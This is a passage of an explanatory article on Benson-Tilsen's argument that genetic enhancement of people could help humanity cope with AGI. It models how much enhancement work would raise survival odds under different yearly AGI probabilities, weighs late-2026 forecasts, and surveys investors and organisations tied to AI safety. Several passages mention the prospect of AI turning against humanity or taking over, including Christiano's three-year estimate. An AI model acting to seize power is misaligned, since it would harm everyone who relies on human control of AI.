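Benson-Tilsen's main answer is that nobody should be very confident that AGI will come soon. In *New cause area* he rejects forecasts that give it more than an 80% chance within 15 years. He thinks AI models got most of their abilities by imitating huge amounts of human work, and that they still learn much less efficiently than people and are worse at forming useful new concepts. Mother Jones reports that he sees only about a 20% chance of AGI turning against humanity by 2050.

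He also wants governments to pause AI development and considers this the top priority. But he thinks a pause would only postpone the danger unless people used the time to find a lasting solution. As he puts it, "you still need an out". Smarter people might find one, work out how to make the pause last, or improve society enough that fewer people wanted AGI.

Even a distant solution can be worth speeding up. Suppose AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving each year, and that it kills everyone if it comes before enhanced people have made the world safe. If they would otherwise succeed in 50 years and extra work brings that forward to 40, the chance of survival rises by:

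(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

Benson-Tilsen uses yearly chances of 5% and 10% as examples. The table adds a lower and a higher figure:

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance within 15 years | Extra chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 5% | 54% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 79% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 16% | 93% | 0.08 percentage points |

This is a good reply to people who dismiss any project that takes 40 years. If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, it will probably arrive within 15 years, but there is enough chance of a later date to make the work valuable. However, the calculation assumes that the enhanced people would certainly succeed and that today's work could save ten years. A project with a budget of about $100,000 is unlikely to save that much time. Saving one year, by moving success from year 50 to year 49, would add only 0.4 percentage points at a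 5% yearly chance.

Forecasts from late 2026 mostly count against the plan. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. A child from an embryo transferred now would be three by then. If Patel's forecast means a 50% chance by the end of 2030, the yearly chance is about 16%, and work on genetic enhancement would add almost nothing to the chance of survival. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said the same month that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years.

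The researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower transition. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, which is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 5%. Benson-Tilsen's argument still partly holds at that rate, but the child would be only 13 in 2040. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate of 20% by 2050 is equivalent to about 1% a year, and at that rate the child would probably grow up in time.

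This comparison is rough because some of the forecasters are predicting different events. Matching human experts, automating all work and taking over the world could happen years apart. Patel became much more optimistic about the speed of AI progress largely because of advances in mathematics. Those advances count against Benson-Tilsen's view that models mostly imitate people, although mathematics may be unusually easy to train on because computers can check proofs.

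Unless AI development is paused, genetic enhancement can help with AGI only if these forecasts are wrong by decades. A pause of 30 years or more would make it a serious option, but the people who achieved the pause would deserve most of the credit for the extra time.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such an effort if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts that a smaller one would be faster. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with intelligence by studying living people, but no similar data exist for changes to adult brains. Researchers would have to try one intervention after another, and each experiment might take months or years.

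He also hopes that a credible plan for enhancing people would weaken the case for building AGI, because society could get some of the same benefits without the danger. He expects the effect to be small, and many AI developers have other motives, such as money and status.

### Four investors and their connection to AI safety

Mother Jones groups together several wealthy investors in genetics companies because they have also invested in AI. Investing in both does not show that they invested in genetics to protect people from AI. Some have long-standing connections to AI safety, while others have disclosed none.

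Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has the strongest connection to AI safety. He has donated to MIRI and to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and awards AI safety PhD fellowships in his name. He has also reportedly invested in Orchid, though this does not make the company an AI safety project.

Sam Altman, an investor in Preventive and a co-founder of Merge Labs, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But he also runs OpenAI, one of the companies building the technology that Benson-Tilsen wants governments to stop, and he is not part of the group that sees enhancement as an alternative to AGI.

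Brian Armstrong, another investor in Preventive, is openly interested in enhancement, but his public reasons for backing the company do not include AI safety.

Peter Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, where Benson-Tilsen worked, but has since become a public critic of people who want to halt AI. His firm invested in Nucleus and Neuralink, and the founders of Orchid and Origin Genomics received his fellowships. These ties are poor evidence that any of the four companies shares the aims of AI safety researchers.

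### Which organisations have a stated link

This table sorts the main organisations by their strongest known link to concerns about AI. An "AI aim" can be to make AI safer, help people keep up with it or connect people to it more closely.

| Organisation | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Genomics Project | States an AI aim | Wants smarter people who can deal with AGI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | States an AI aim | Presents enhancement as a way to keep pace with AI |
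| Foresight Institute | States an AI aim | Supports brain emulation and interfaces as help with alignment |
| Bootstrap Bio (closed) | States an AI aim | Its founders wanted more people able to control AI |
| E11 Bio | States an AI aim | E11 Bio lists the alignment essay on its own blog, though its main aims are cheaper maps and medical research |
| Eon Systems | States an AI aim | Wants uploaded people to keep up with superintelligence |
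| Neuralink | States an AI aim | Musk founded it to join people with AI, but its trials are medical |
| Merge Labs | States an AI aim | Wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, without presenting this mainly as safety work |
| Paradromics | States an AI aim | Expects users to control AI through its implant, which is a product goal |
| Preventive | Has a funder with an AI aim | Altman is an investor, but the company works on preventing disease |
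| Orchid | Has a funder with an AI aim | Buterin is a reported investor, but the company screens for disease |
| Genomic Prediction, Herasight and Nucleus | Only cited by others | People worried about AI point to them as early examples of genetic enhancement |
| Janelia, FlyWire and MICrONS | Only cited by others | Supporters of emulation rely on their maps, which the teams made for brain research |
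| Synchron, Precision and Science | Only cited by others | Advocates of neural interfaces point to such devices, but the companies' main work is medical |
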